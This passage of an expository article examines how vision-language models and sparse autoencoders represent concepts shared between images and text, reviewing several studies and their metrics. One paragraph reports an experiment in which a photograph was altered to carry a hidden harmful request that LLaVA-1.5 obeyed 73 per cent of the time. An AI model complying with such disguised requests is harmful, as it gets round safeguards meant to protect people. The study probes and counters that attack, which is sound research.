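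The researchers selected neurons that raised the score of the caption's noun, so the finding that these neurons promote suitable words is partly a result of that selection. The regions of the image where the neurons were active are more independent evidence. For 12 kinds of object, these regions matched the object's outline better than the active regions of random neurons from the same layers did.

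The researchers then switched neurons off, starting with those that contributed most. Switching off 6,400 reduced the noun's probability by 80 per cent on average, while switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. GPT-J has 458,752 such neurons (28 layers of 16,384), so 6,400 is only about 1.4 per cent of them, but it is still far more than a single "horse" neuron.

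These "multimodal" neurons respond to pictures and promote words, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to both pictures and words. But they suggest how a text latent might come to respond to a photograph. GPT-J's weights never changed, so its neurons promoted these words before it received any images. If a photograph activates them, they add the directions for suitable words to the residual stream, and a latent in a later layer could respond to those directions. The latent's response to the photograph would then depend on earlier neurons having promoted words for it, so the picture would be less independent of the word than it appears.

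### Where image tokens start to match text latents

If the translation happens inside the language model, image tokens should match text latents better in later layers. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested this by connecting CLIP's image encoder to Google's Gemma 2 2B with a linear layer, keeping both networks frozen. Freezing the language model let them use existing text-trained autoencoders for each of its layers. The combined model scored about as well as the original LLaVA on several benchmarks, so poor matches wouldn't simply mean it couldn't interpret pictures.

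Venhoff and colleagues measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the image tokens, what fraction of latents were active, and whether the latents' descriptions fitted the picture. To test the descriptions, they removed latents that were active on more than 5 per cent of the images or 0.5 per cent of the text data, took the three strongest remaining latents across all the image tokens, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. All three measures converged at around layer 18 of 26.

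The description test is somewhat lenient, because one match out of three is enough. If an unrelated description has a 5 per cent chance of fitting something in a busy photograph, at least one of three will fit about 14 per cent of the time. But this leniency can't easily explain a steep rise from one layer to the next, and the other two measures don't depend on GPT-4o.

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues give concrete examples in a post on the forum LessWrong, which they call a work in progress. They used a version of LLaVA based on an earlier Gemma model, with autoencoders trained on the original language model. For each of 100 kinds of object, they looked for the latents that most often responded to 100 pictures of it. These are the most frequent ones for dolphins:

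| Layer | Description of the latent | Dolphin pictures that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooking recipes and server deployment | 30 of 100 |
| 6 | a book called *The Blue Zones* | 25 of 100 |
| 10 | underwater animals and marine research | 88 of 100 |
| 12 | oceanic fauna and their habitats | 77 of 100 |

Only the later latents have a sensible connection to dolphins, and even those are quite broad, since marine research is a topic rather than an animal. Other results at the same depth made less sense. At layer 10, a latent for ageing skin responded to 59 of 100 pictures of clouds, and one for characters and storytelling responded to 62 of 100 pictures of skyscrapers.

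A latent labelled as cloud computing at layer 12 responded to 89 of 100 pictures of clouds, though clouds in the sky have little in common with cloud computing except the word. An autoencoder trained on an instruction-tuned version of the language model had a latent labelled "the word 'cloud' in various contexts", which responded to 80 of the pictures. If these labels are right, the pictures activated latents through the word "cloud", which didn't appear in them.

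This undermines a central assumption of the argument for testing with pictures, which is that a word detector rarely responds to them. The earlier worked example put the chance of a response at only 2 per cent. If it were 80 per cent, as for this latent, a response would slightly lower the probability of a concept, from 20 to about 16 per cent. That rate is probably too high for a typical word detector, because Chen and colleagues reported this latent because it responded to so many pictures. But the result shows that a model's representation of a picture can be close enough to that of its name to activate a latent for the word.

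Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the pictures from the latents. It did nearly as well as LLaVA's image encoder, and worked best with latents from layer 10. The latents therefore preserve a lot of information about the pictures, but the classifier can work even if their labels are wrong. For example, it could use a latent labelled "recipes" to identify dolphins if that latent activated for every picture of a dolphin and no other pictures.

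### Later layers don't always bring agreement

The pattern is similar in LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA. *Line of Sight* had people describe what activated a sample of latents in text and, separately, in images. A latent counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The proportion of multimodal latents increased from layer 8 to layer 24. These autoencoders were trained on images as well as text, so the result is weaker evidence about features found in text alone.

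*Line of Sight* also casts doubt on how much the matches in late layers matter. Replacing all the image tokens with zeros in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but replacing them after layer 12 barely affected the descriptions' coherence. By then, the model seems to have moved the information it needs to the text tokens. Image tokens may therefore resemble text most closely when the model has largely finished using them. However, coherence is an imperfect measure, because a description can be coherent and wrong.

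Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* that image tokens moved towards the text pattern in Gemma's later layers, but not in Llama 3.1 8B's. They also trained the linear layer with an extra penalty for producing image tokens that the text autoencoders couldn't rebuild. With this penalty, the tokens matched the text pattern from the start in all the language models they tested, and the strongest latents fitted the picture more than three times as often on average.

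This shows that a frozen language model can process pictures in terms of its text latents without needing many layers. But agreement in these models is weaker evidence about ordinary ones, because Kravets and colleagues trained the linear layer to produce it. The layer at which pictures match text seems to depend partly on how the connection was trained, not only on the language model.

| Study | Language model | Autoencoders trained on | Where image tokens matched text |
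|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, frozen | text | from about layer 18 of 26 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma 2B, adapted to images | text | layers 10 and 12, but not 0 or 6 |
| *Line of Sight* | Vicuna 7B, adapted to images | text and images | increasingly from layer 8 to layer 24 |
| Kravets and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, frozen | text | no late convergence without the extra penalty |

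Even when a latent's description matches an object in a picture, the latent may respond most strongly to another part of the picture. Kravets and colleagues took latents whose descriptions named an object in the photograph and checked whether the image token where each latent was most active lay on that object. With Gemma 2 2B and CLIP's image encoder, it did only 20 per cent of the time. In one photograph, a latent for cats responded most strongly to a patch with no cat in it. With DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, the most active token lay on the object 93 per cent of the time.

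This is probably because CLIP learned to match whole pictures with captions, so its patch vectors can contain information about the rest of the scene. A latent that activates on such a patch may reflect the photograph's overall subject more than the cat's location. Researchers who record only the highest activation in each picture will miss this difference.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* reports an overlap in LLaVA-1.5 between the latents active for a word and those active for its picture, but both sets come from text rather than image tokens. For the word, the researchers asked LLaVA a question such as "What is a clock?" For the picture, they showed it a picture of a clock, asked for a description, and recorded the latents active in its written answer. That description is likely to mention the clock's hands and numbers, if not the word itself,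 so a latent that responded only to text about clocks could produce the overlap. The researchers call the result qualitative.

A second comparison in the same study does use image tokens. Most of the image patches that activated latents at the language model's input still activated latents at layer 6, and so did some additional patches. This suggests that visual information persists through the early layers, but not that it has already taken the same form as text.

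### Why an early match can be an accident

An autoencoder trained on text can represent an image token only with the latents it learned from text. If it reconstructs the token badly, those latents capture little of what the token contains, and the strongest one may match the picture by chance.

The toy autoencoder from earlier shows how this happens. Its latents for bridges, dogs and tax law all lie in two dimensions. Suppose the model also has a third dimension, which text never uses but images do. In an early layer, a photograph of a bridge produces the activation (0.3, 0.1, 4). The bridge latent comes on at 0.3 and the dog latent at 0.1, so the strongest latent matches the picture. But the autoencoder returns (0.3, 0.1, 0), which accounts for only

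$$\frac{0.3^2+0.1^2}{0.3^2+0.1^2+4^2}\approx 0.6\%$$

of the vector's squared length. A photograph of a ferry might produce (0.3, 0.1, −4), which activates the same latents at the same strengths. The model separates the bridge from the ferry almost entirely in the third dimension, which the autoencoder doesn't cover.

Suppose that in a later layer the bridge photograph produces (2, 0.1, 0.5) instead. The bridge latent is again the strongest, but the reconstruction now accounts for about 94 per cent of the squared length. A researcher who looked only at the top latent would count both layers as matches. It therefore matters that Venhoff and colleagues' reconstruction and description measures improved at around the same layer. Good reconstruction makes it more likely that the active latents describe most of what the model represents, although it doesn't prove that the label is right.

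Because of the same limitation, a text-trained autoencoder may find nothing sensible in an early layer even if the image tokens there have meaning in a form it can't describe. *LatentLens* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It compares image tokens with the model's representations of words in context, not just with a fixed list of word vectors. By this measure, 60 to 85 per cent of image tokens were interpretable in most models and layers.

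*LatentLens* qualifies the finding that GPT-J's image vectors were no closer to suitable words than random ones, because the nearest single word may be a poor guide to a vector that resembles a word in a particular sentence. But it covers different models, so it doesn't show that GPT-J's image vectors were readable. An image token with an interpretable neighbour also doesn't necessarily share a latent with text, because it can be closer to suitable words than to others and still differ from them in much of its content. Early layers may therefore contain recognisable visual information before pictures and text activate the same latents.

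### Faces drawn with text

In *Visual Features Across Modalities* (2025), Tarng, Goel and Kauvar describe several features, including the eye feature in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which responds to both prose and faces drawn with text. They had Claude draw simple faces in ASCII and SVG, removed comments that might identify the parts, and recorded activations in Claude Haiku 3.5.

The eye feature needed little context to respond. In ASCII, one underscore, some slashes for the forehead and two @ signs were enough. In SVG, the eyes only had to come after a circle for the face. But when Tarng and colleagues moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the feature stopped responding to them. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the eyes cannot depend on a face that comes later.

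An SVG dog drawn by a person shows the effect of order more clearly. No nose feature responded when the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, but one did when the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. The order of the code doesn't change an SVG picture unless shapes overlap, so the feature depends on what the model has read so far, not on the finished drawing. This is a limitation, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the feature has the wrong meaning, since someone watching an artist draw might not recognise a lone circle as a nose either.

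The features also responded to the wrong parts of drawings. In another drawing of a dog, the eye feature responded to the ears and nose as well as the eyes. The mouth feature normally responded most strongly to the curve of the dog's jowl. When the researchers moved the code for the mouth away from the eyes, the feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar and kept responding through to the bell.

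The collar was a rounded red rectangle, which could easily be a mouth in another drawing. If the feature responded because of that shape, its response was a reasonable interpretation of the shape. But it might also have responded because of the collar's position, if the model predicts that a mouth will follow the eyes. Tarng and colleagues leave this question open. Replacing the collar with a shape in the same position that looks nothing like a mouth would help separate the two explanations.

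The researchers also tested whether such features affect what the model draws. They gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a similar one. Without intervention, it produced almost the same face. When they suppressed a feature that makes the word "smile" more likely, it drew a frown, and at an intermediate suppression strength it drew a straight mouth. Suppressing the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Amplifying a similar feature for "cat" gave the face ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

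These changes involve more than choosing a different word. In the code for the original face, the mouth is a curve whose ends are 60 units from the top and whose middle is pulled down towards 80. To draw a frown, the model has to pull the middle up. Tarng and colleagues found the features they used for steering in ordinary sentences about smiles, eyes and cats, so features found in prose can influence the geometry of a drawing.

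Tarng and colleagues distinguish perceptual features, which respond to something in the input, from motor features, which make a particular word more likely to come next, and found that motor features were more effective for steering. The "smile" feature acts partly as each, because it was also active just before the mouth in the ASCII face. But the evidence consists of a few chosen drawings. SVG code on the web also often contains labels such as "mouth" or "smile", so the model could have learned from those labels to connect the shapes with the words.

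## How many features are shared, and can the method of analysis create the sharing?

The Golden Gate Bridge latent shows that shared features exist, but not how common they are. Published estimates range from almost none to most features. Researchers disagree partly because they define "shared" differently, and partly because sparse autoencoders can split one concept between two latents or combine two concepts in one latent. Most of the evidence comes from joint embedding models such as CLIP.

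### A gap that doesn't prevent matching

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured the modality gap between image and text embeddings in six models. On a large collection of captioned pictures from the web, CLIP's average image embedding and average text embedding were 0.72 apart, with each embedding scaled to length 1. CLIP still matched pictures and captions correctly 97 per cent of the time in batches of 256.

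Both can be true because matching only requires the right caption to score higher than the others. Suppose an image's vector is **c** + **a** and a caption's vector is **c′** + **b**. The vectors **c** and **c′** stand for content, while **a** and **b** are fixed offsets for "image" and "text", at right angles to all content. The similarity is then

$$(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{a})\cdot(\mathbf{c}'+\mathbf{b})=\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{c}'+\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}$$

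The last term is the same for every caption, so it doesn't affect which caption ranks first. Dhimoïla's team proves a more general version, in which the offsets can vary between inputs as long as the image-specific information is at right angles to the text-specific information. So we can't tell from a large gap whether the model represents baseball the same way in pictures and captions.

### What the modality score measures

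To look at individual concepts, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of images and captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They gave each latent a modality score, which is the share of its average activity that comes from images:

$$\text{modality score}=\frac{\bar z_{\text{image}}}{\bar z_{\text{image}}+\bar z_{\text{text}}}$$

A latent that responds only to images scores 1, and one that responds only to text scores 0. In all four models studied (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2), the scores clustered at these two extremes. Some latents scored close to one half, but when each latent was weighted by its average activity, those that respond to a single modality carried almost all of the weight.

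A score of one half means only that a latent is equally active for images and text. In the invented examples below, each of the first three latents activates on one input in 100, usually with a strength of 2.

| What activates the latent | Average activity for images | Average activity for text | Modality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of cats, captions about cats | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of cats, tax documents | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
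| Photographs of cats, captions about cats (at strength 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| Every input | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The score can't distinguish a cat latent from one that responds to cat photographs and tax documents, or from one that is always active. It also makes the third latent look like an image latent, although that latent responds to cats in both text and images. The score also depends on the choice of data. If cats appear in pictures twice as often as in captions, a perfect cat latent scores 0.67.

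The autoencoder can also make a latent look more specialised than its direction is. Papadimitriou's team tested how well each latent's direction, used alone, could tell image embeddings from text embeddings. Many directions did little better than guessing, even though their latents were active almost exclusively for one modality. This happens because the autoencoder's cut-off sets all but the strongest responses to zero. Suppose a zebra latent's raw response is 0.32 for a photograph of a zebra and 0.27 for a caption about one, and the cut-off is 0.30. The latent is then active for the photograph but not for the caption, so it gets a modality score of 1 even though the two raw responses are nearly equal.

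### Latents that work in pairs

If most latents respond to only one modality, a picture and its caption must owe much of their similarity to different latents. Papadimitriou's team measured this with a bridge score. For an image latent *i* and a text latent *j* with directions **d**ᵢ and **d**ⱼ, it is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\right]\times(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)$$

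The first factor averages the product of the two latents' strengths over matching picture-caption pairs, so it is large if they tend to be active together. The second is large if their directions are similar. Suppose two banana latents are active together in 2 per cent of pairs, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4, and their directions have a cosine of 0.6. Their bridge score is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0024. If their directions were at right angles, the score would be zero however often they were active together.

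Adding up all the bridge scores gives the average similarity between a reconstructed picture and its reconstructed caption:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{y}}\right]=\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}$$

Each reconstruction is a sum of latents' directions, so the dot product of a picture's reconstruction and a caption's is a sum over pairs of latents *i* and *j*. The terms with *i* = *j* come from single latents that are active for both the picture and the caption, and the rest come from pairs of different latents. The model can therefore relate pictures of bananas to the word "banana" even when no latent responds to both.

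A high bridge score doesn't guarantee that two latents have the same meaning. In CLIP, a text latent for "banana" had links to several image latents, including ones for bananas on a table, in someone's hand and cut up. An image latent for surfboards had links to a cluster of related descriptions. Some of these links may reflect association rather than shared meaning, since a picture of a surfboard often has a caption about waves. The score also favours common concepts, because rare ones have low average activity.

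### Counts that depend on where the line is drawn

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the same kind of model. In *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, they describe features shared by both modalities as "the majority". For each picture and its caption, they divided a feature's activation on the picture by the sum of its activations on both. They averaged this ratio over about 15,000 pairs to get a "modality dominance score". They classed features scoring more than one standard deviation above the average for all features as image-dominant, those more than one below as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal.

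This rule almost guarantees that most features will be classed as cross-modal. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of them lie within one standard deviation of the average, wherever the average is. A model whose features all scored between 0.95 and 0.99, and so responded almost entirely to images, could still have most of them classed as cross-modal. The ratio can also exceed 1, which a share can't do, when Yan and colleagues apply it to CLIP's own output dimensions, because these can be negative. For example, an activation of 0.3 for the picture and −0.2 for the caption gives a ratio of 3.

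The researchers ran ablations in which they removed groups of CLIP's 1,024 output dimensions. The study's table of these ablations appears to list 426 image-dominant, 554 text-dominant and only 44 cross-modal dimensions, which would make about 4 per cent of them shared. But the published rule can't produce these numbers. If the 426 dimensions all scored 1 and the 554 all scored 0, the average would be 0.43 and the standard deviation 0.50, so the 554 would be within one standard deviation of the average and should count as cross-modal. Changing the scores of the two groups, or of the remaining 44, doesn't solve the problem. The table probably used a different cut-off, and neither "the majority" nor 44 is a dependable count.

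The groups seem to differ in what they contain. In one experiment, Yan's team altered a landscape photograph so that its embedding resembled that of an image of a written harmful request. LLaVA-1.5 complied with the hidden request 73 per cent of the time. The team then tried to reverse the effect by altering the photograph again so that one group of its features matched those of a harmless image.

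| Features made to match a harmless image | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| none | 73.3% |
| image-dominant | 62.7% |
| random selection | 54.3% |
| cross-modal | 35.4% |
| text-dominant | 24.9% |

The text-dominant features therefore carried much of the harmful meaning, even though the input was a picture. The team found a similar pattern when it copied features from a picture of a horse into the image generator Stable Diffusion and prompted it for an animal. Text-dominant features made the result look more like a horse, while image-dominant features transferred the background and texture. A feature that responds more strongly to text can evidently still represent the subject of a picture.

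Whether a feature is image-dominant or text-dominant also depends on how people tend to depict and describe things. Removing image-dominant features from photographs changed the classification of women by 17.7 per cent and of men by 5.6 per cent. Removing text-dominant features from captions affected men more, with changes of 28.7 per cent for men and 7.3 per cent for women. This may reflect stereotypes in the data more than how CLIP represents gender.

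Comparing the meanings of a latent's images and texts avoids the problem with tax documents, but it requires a decision about how similar the meanings have to be. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 latents from a late layer of LLaVA-NeXT. A larger model wrote one label for the images that activated each latent most and another for the texts. Of the 5,000 latents, 249 had both labels. A latent counted as multimodal if two other models both rated its labels as similar enough.

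| Similarity required | Multimodal latents | Share of the 249 with both labels | Share of all 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 223 | 90% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 132 | 53% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 23 | 9% | 0.5% |

The model, the autoencoder and the labels are the same in every row. Lanza and colleagues chose 0.8 as a compromise between finding many latents and requiring consistent meanings, which is reasonable but makes the count of 132 partly arbitrary. When they repeated the analysis on the first 1,000 latents, the number of multimodal ones fell from 19 with the original data to 9 with pictures and questions based on COCO. Any errors in the machine-written labels would also affect these counts.

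At every threshold, multimodal latents made up less than 5 per cent of the 5,000 examined. At the 0.8 threshold, 2,291 latents counted as textual and 470 as visual. Joint embedding models are therefore not the only models with few multimodal latents, but this count includes a latent only if the labelling model finds a clear theme in both its images and its texts.

### Why an autoencoder splits or merges a concept

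An autoencoder might split a concept because the model represents it in different directions for images and text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, looked for such differences in CLIP and three similar models. They trained one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, so that neither had to fit both. They then ran both on matching pictures and captions and measured how strongly each image latent's activity correlated with each text latent's. Strongly correlated latents probably represent the same concept. They compared the latents' directions using cosine distance, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles.

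An image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but their cosine distance was 0.42, which means their directions were about 55 degrees apart. For a pair of latents about policemen, the cosine distance was 0.50, an angle of 60 degrees. In all four models, more strongly correlated latents tended to have more similar directions. But even among pairs with correlations of at least 0.8, the distances didn't centre on zero.

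Some of this distance could come from the autoencoders, since retraining alone can change a latent's direction. Across the five autoencoders that Papadimitriou's team trained on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, the average cosine between corresponding directions was only 0.16, which is a distance of 0.84. For the 512 most active latents, which accounted for about 99 per cent of all activity, the average cosine was 0.92, a distance of 0.08. These figures are for a different model, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that a distance of 0.42 is well above what retraining alone would usually produce if the baseball latents are among the most active, but that retraining could account for it if they are not.

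Suppose each of *n* concepts has one direction for images and another for text, and an input rarely contains more than one concept. Lee and colleagues predict that an autoencoder trained on both modalities, with at least 2*n* latents, will reconstruct the embeddings best by giving each direction its own latent. Every concept then splits into an image latent and a text latent, even though the embeddings of a picture and its caption may be fairly similar.

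An autoencoder with fewer than 2*n* latents has to combine some directions. If two equally active directions have a cosine of *r*, the best single replacement lies halfway between them, and each loses a fraction

$$\frac{1-r}{2}$$

of its squared length. Combining the two baseball directions would lose 21 per cent. Now suppose, with an invented figure, that the directions for photographs of baseball and photographs of softball have a cosine of 0.9. Combining those would lose only 5 per cent, so a small autoencoder would do that first. The result would be an image latent that mixes two sports, while baseball would still be split between images and text.

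The same process can create false agreement between modalities. If the direction for zebra photographs were closer to the direction for horse captions than to the one for zebra captions, a small autoencoder might combine zebra photographs and horse captions in one latent. That latent would respond to both photographs and captions and have a balanced modality score, but it would not correspond to any single concept in the model. The outcome depends only on the angles between the directions and how active they are. Even a large autoencoder can have this problem, because many of its latents may never become active.

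Lee's team tested these predictions on artificial embeddings with known directions. When the image and text directions were close but not identical, the joint autoencoder tended to combine them, and it recovered them less accurately than two separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents. When the directions were identical, the joint autoencoder did better because it didn't have to learn each one twice.

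### Rewarding an autoencoder for agreement

Some researchers deal with the split by adding an alignment loss when they train the autoencoder. This term favours latents that are active for both a picture and its caption. It makes shared latents more likely, so their existence is partly a result of the training.

Lee's team worked out the effect in the simplest case, with one concept and two directions whose cosine is *r*. All quantities below are multiples of the concept's mean squared activation. If the autoencoder uses two latents, it reconstructs both directions perfectly and gets no reward for agreement, so its total loss is 0. If it uses one latent halfway between them, it loses (1 − *r*)/2 in each modality, or 1 − *r* altogether. Both inputs now activate that latent, which earns a reward of λ(1 + *r*)/2, where λ sets the importance of agreement. Using a single latent is better if the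 reward exceeds the cost:

$$\lambda>\frac{2(1-r)}{1+r}$$

The baseball directions have a cosine of *r* = 0.58, so they combine when λ exceeds 0.84/1.58, or about 0.53. At λ = 0.5, the autoencoder has separate image and text latents for baseball. At λ = 0.6, it has one shared latent, although CLIP is the same in both cases, and the reconstruction error in each modality rises from zero to 0.21 times the mean squared activation. Directions with a cosine of 0.9 combine at a λ of about 0.11, and directions with a cosine of 0.1 don't combine until λ exceeds 1.64.

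Another form of alignment loss penalises each latent according to its combined activity on the picture and the caption. If the concept always has a strength of 1, the baseball directions combine when λ is between about 0.57 and about 1.26. Above that range, the penalty outweighs reconstruction and neither direction activates any latent.

Both methods rely on which pictures and captions go together, so they can also reward latents that combine different concepts that often occur together. If photographs of baseball often have captions about the crowd, both methods partly reward a latent that responds to baseball in pictures and crowds in text. The simplified case excludes this possibility because it contains only one concept.

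As an alternative, Lee's team trained separate autoencoders for images and text, then renumbered the text latents so that correlated image and text latents had the same number. This didn't change any latent's direction. The team tested each method on CLIP by comparing lists of active latents instead of the original embeddings. In one test, they used these lists to find the right caption for a COCO picture, or vice versa. In the other, they classified ImageNet pictures by comparing them with category names.

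| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Right caption ranked first | Right picture ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Joint, with the reward for agreement | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Joint, with the combined-activity penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate autoencoders, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
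| Separate autoencoders, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

Unmatched autoencoders fail because their latents are numbered arbitrarily, so latent 40 might mean "baseball" in one and "kitchen" in the other. Matching the latents corrects this, and it more than doubled the best competing result for finding captions. The penalty on combined activity did slightly better on ImageNet but had the largest reconstruction error. The reward for agreement barely changed the reconstruction error and didn't improve retrieval, perhaps because it was too weak to combine many directions.

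Matched latents were also useful for steering. For each of 80 kinds of object, Lee's team found the text latent that best distinguished captions mentioning the object from other captions. They then added the direction of the matching image latent to the embeddings of 100 pictures without the object. The pictures closest to the changed embeddings contained the object more reliably than those found with competing methods. Captions alone determined which image direction to use, so the matched latents must often have had related meanings.

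This is good evidence that concepts correspond across modalities, but it doesn't show how many features are shared. The procedure finds the best overall one-to-one matching and gives every active image latent a partner, even if the latent has no real counterpart in text and the best available correlation is small.

### The case for real shared structure

Dhimoïla's team studied similar models but argues instead that ordinary autoencoders hide real shared features. They assume that a concept shared by both modalities should have about the same average squared activation, or energy, in each. They encourage this with the reward for agreement described above.

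The two positions are closer than they sound, because the same vectors can fit both. Let **b**, **u** and **v** be three directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and suppose the model represents baseball as

$$\begin{aligned}\text{in pictures:}\quad &\sqrt{0.58}\,\mathbf{b}+\sqrt{0.42}\,\mathbf{u}\\ \text{in captions:}\quad &\sqrt{0.58}\,\mathbf{b}+\sqrt{0.42}\,\mathbf{v}\end{aligned}$$

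The cosine between these two vectors is 0.58, the same as for the real baseball latents. One could describe the model as having two baseball directions, or as having a single direction, **b**, and adding something specific to pictures or to text. Both descriptions reconstruct the embeddings perfectly, so reconstruction alone is not enough to choose between them.

Sparsity may favour either description. With two separate directions, each concept needs only one active latent, while a shared direction needs another latent for the addition. But if **u** is a general "picture" direction that every concept uses, 1,000 concepts require 1,002 directions instead of 2,000, and a picture with five concepts activates six latents instead of five. Needing fewer directions may justify the extra active latent in a small autoencoder, but may not in a large one that allows very few active latents.

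Dhimoïla and colleagues tested their method on artificial embeddings that two different sets of features could produce equally well, varying how similar a concept's image and text directions were. When the directions were almost identical, the ordinary autoencoder recovered the true pattern of activity poorly, with an average similarity of 0.29. The version with the reward reached 0.52, which is still far from perfect. When the directions clearly differed, the two versions did about equally well, at 0.83 and 0.81. With a mild reward, the autoencoder therefore recovered shared features that the ordinary version had missed, without creating many where none existed.

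On CLIP, the reward for agreement had almost no effect below a certain strength, and at ten times that strength it consistently produced latents that were active on every input. Such latents meet the requirement for agreement but represent nothing, as in the last row of the table of modality scores. The researchers therefore chose the strongest reward that kept the loss in explained variance below 0.05, and saw no such latents at that setting.

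For the real models, they divided the latents into bimodal and unimodal groups and calculated how much of the similarity between pictures and captions each group explained. A ratio above 1 means the bimodal latents explained more. They also removed the unimodal latents and measured how much worse the model became at matching pictures with captions. In the table below, the first number is for the ordinary autoencoder and the second is for the one with the reward.

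| Model | Bimodal-to-unimodal ratio | Reconstruction error | Loss of recall without unimodal latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.33 → 4.23 | 0.141 → 0.163 | 0.224 → 0.125 |
| CLIP-L | 1.57 → 4.09 | 0.207 → 0.213 | 0.039 → 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 → 16.02 | 0.246 → 0.257 | 0.037 → 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 8.74 → 16.58 | 0.244 → 0.253 | 0.001 → 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 → 2.18 | 0.212 → 0.214 | 0.023 → 0.006 |
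| SigLIP2 | 0.71 → 1.48 | 0.115 → 0.115 | 0.007 → −0.006 |

The study's text reports a more than tenfold rise in the ratio across models, but only CLIP's ratio rose that much. In the other models it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. Perhaps more interesting, the ratio was already above 1 in four of the six models without any reward. The recall figures also support the idea of a shared core, since five of the models barely needed their unimodal latents for matching. But even with the reward, CLIP lost 0.125 in recall when these latents were removed, so they still carried information that connects pictures with captions.

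Dhimoïla's team defines "bimodal" broadly, as any latent with a modality score from 0.05 to 0.95, calculated from squared activations. A latent with 18 times as much energy for images as for text therefore qualifies. This definition helps to reconcile the team's finding that most latents are bimodal with Papadimitriou's finding that most respond to one modality, because a latent with a score of 0.9 looks specialised on a histogram but still counts as bimodal. Both teams agree that a small number of very active latents respond to a single modality. Dhimoïla's team regards these as general markers of "image" or "text", and found that removing all the unimodal latents nearly closed the modality gap.

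Restricting calculations to bimodal latents also made it easier to edit embeddings. For example, adding the text "is not red but blue" to a picture of a ruby should lead to a picture of a sapphire. With all the text's latents, the result was far from the embeddings of real pictures. With only the bimodal ones, it was closer, and retrieval was about as good. This suggests that bimodal latents contain much of the meaning the two modalities share, but it doesn't show that each latent has the same meaning in both.

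### How much depends on the type of autoencoder

The comparison above used a matching-pursuit autoencoder, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. Dhimoïla's team also analysed CLIP with other common types of autoencoder, which differ mainly in how they decide which latents stay active. The table gives the ratio of bimodal to unimodal contributions for each type.

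| Type of autoencoder | 4,096 latents, about 20 active | 32,768 latents, about 50 active |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 1.71 |
| JumpReLU | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Matching pursuit with the reward | 4.23 | 2.69 |

With 4,096 latents, the ratio for ordinary autoencoders ranges from 0.33 to 1.98, a sixfold difference for the same model. The choice of autoencoder alone could lead a researcher to conclude that CLIP relies mostly on separate features or mostly on shared ones. Matching pursuit had the lowest ratio, so the large improvement from the reward is partly due to its low starting point.

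The larger autoencoders provide the best evidence that the reward doesn't create all of the sharing. BatchTopK reached a ratio of 2.71 without any reward for agreement, slightly higher than matching pursuit reached with the reward. The ratio also rose with size for four of the five ordinary types, which doesn't fit well with the theory that large autoencoders split concepts by modality. However, the larger autoencoders also had more active latents per input, which would make it easier to represent a shared direction together with an addition for each modality. An experiment that varied only the size would test the theory more fairly.

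Another way to avoid rewarding agreement is to improve only how the autoencoder handles images. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained autoencoders on both image patches and text tokens from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They grouped patches that were close together and that the model's attention connected. They penalised latents for spreading over several groups, and groups for using many different latents. Neither penalty involved comparing an image with a text.

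At layer 15, the average overlap between a latent's active patches and the best-fitting group rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Although Liao and colleagues didn't directly reward agreement between images and text, the latents' meanings for the two also became more consistent, by 3.08 per cent on average, according to a language model that compared summaries of them. This could happen when, for example, a park-bench latent stops responding to nearby grass, so that its pictures fit its text better. The improvement is small, but it suggests that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations almost perfectly, as the ordinary one did, and still hide agreement between images and text by separating visual concepts poorly.

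### What each account predicts

Researchers who emphasise separate directions and those who emphasise a shared core make different predictions about several results.

| Test | Prediction if directions are separate | Prediction if there is a shared core | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
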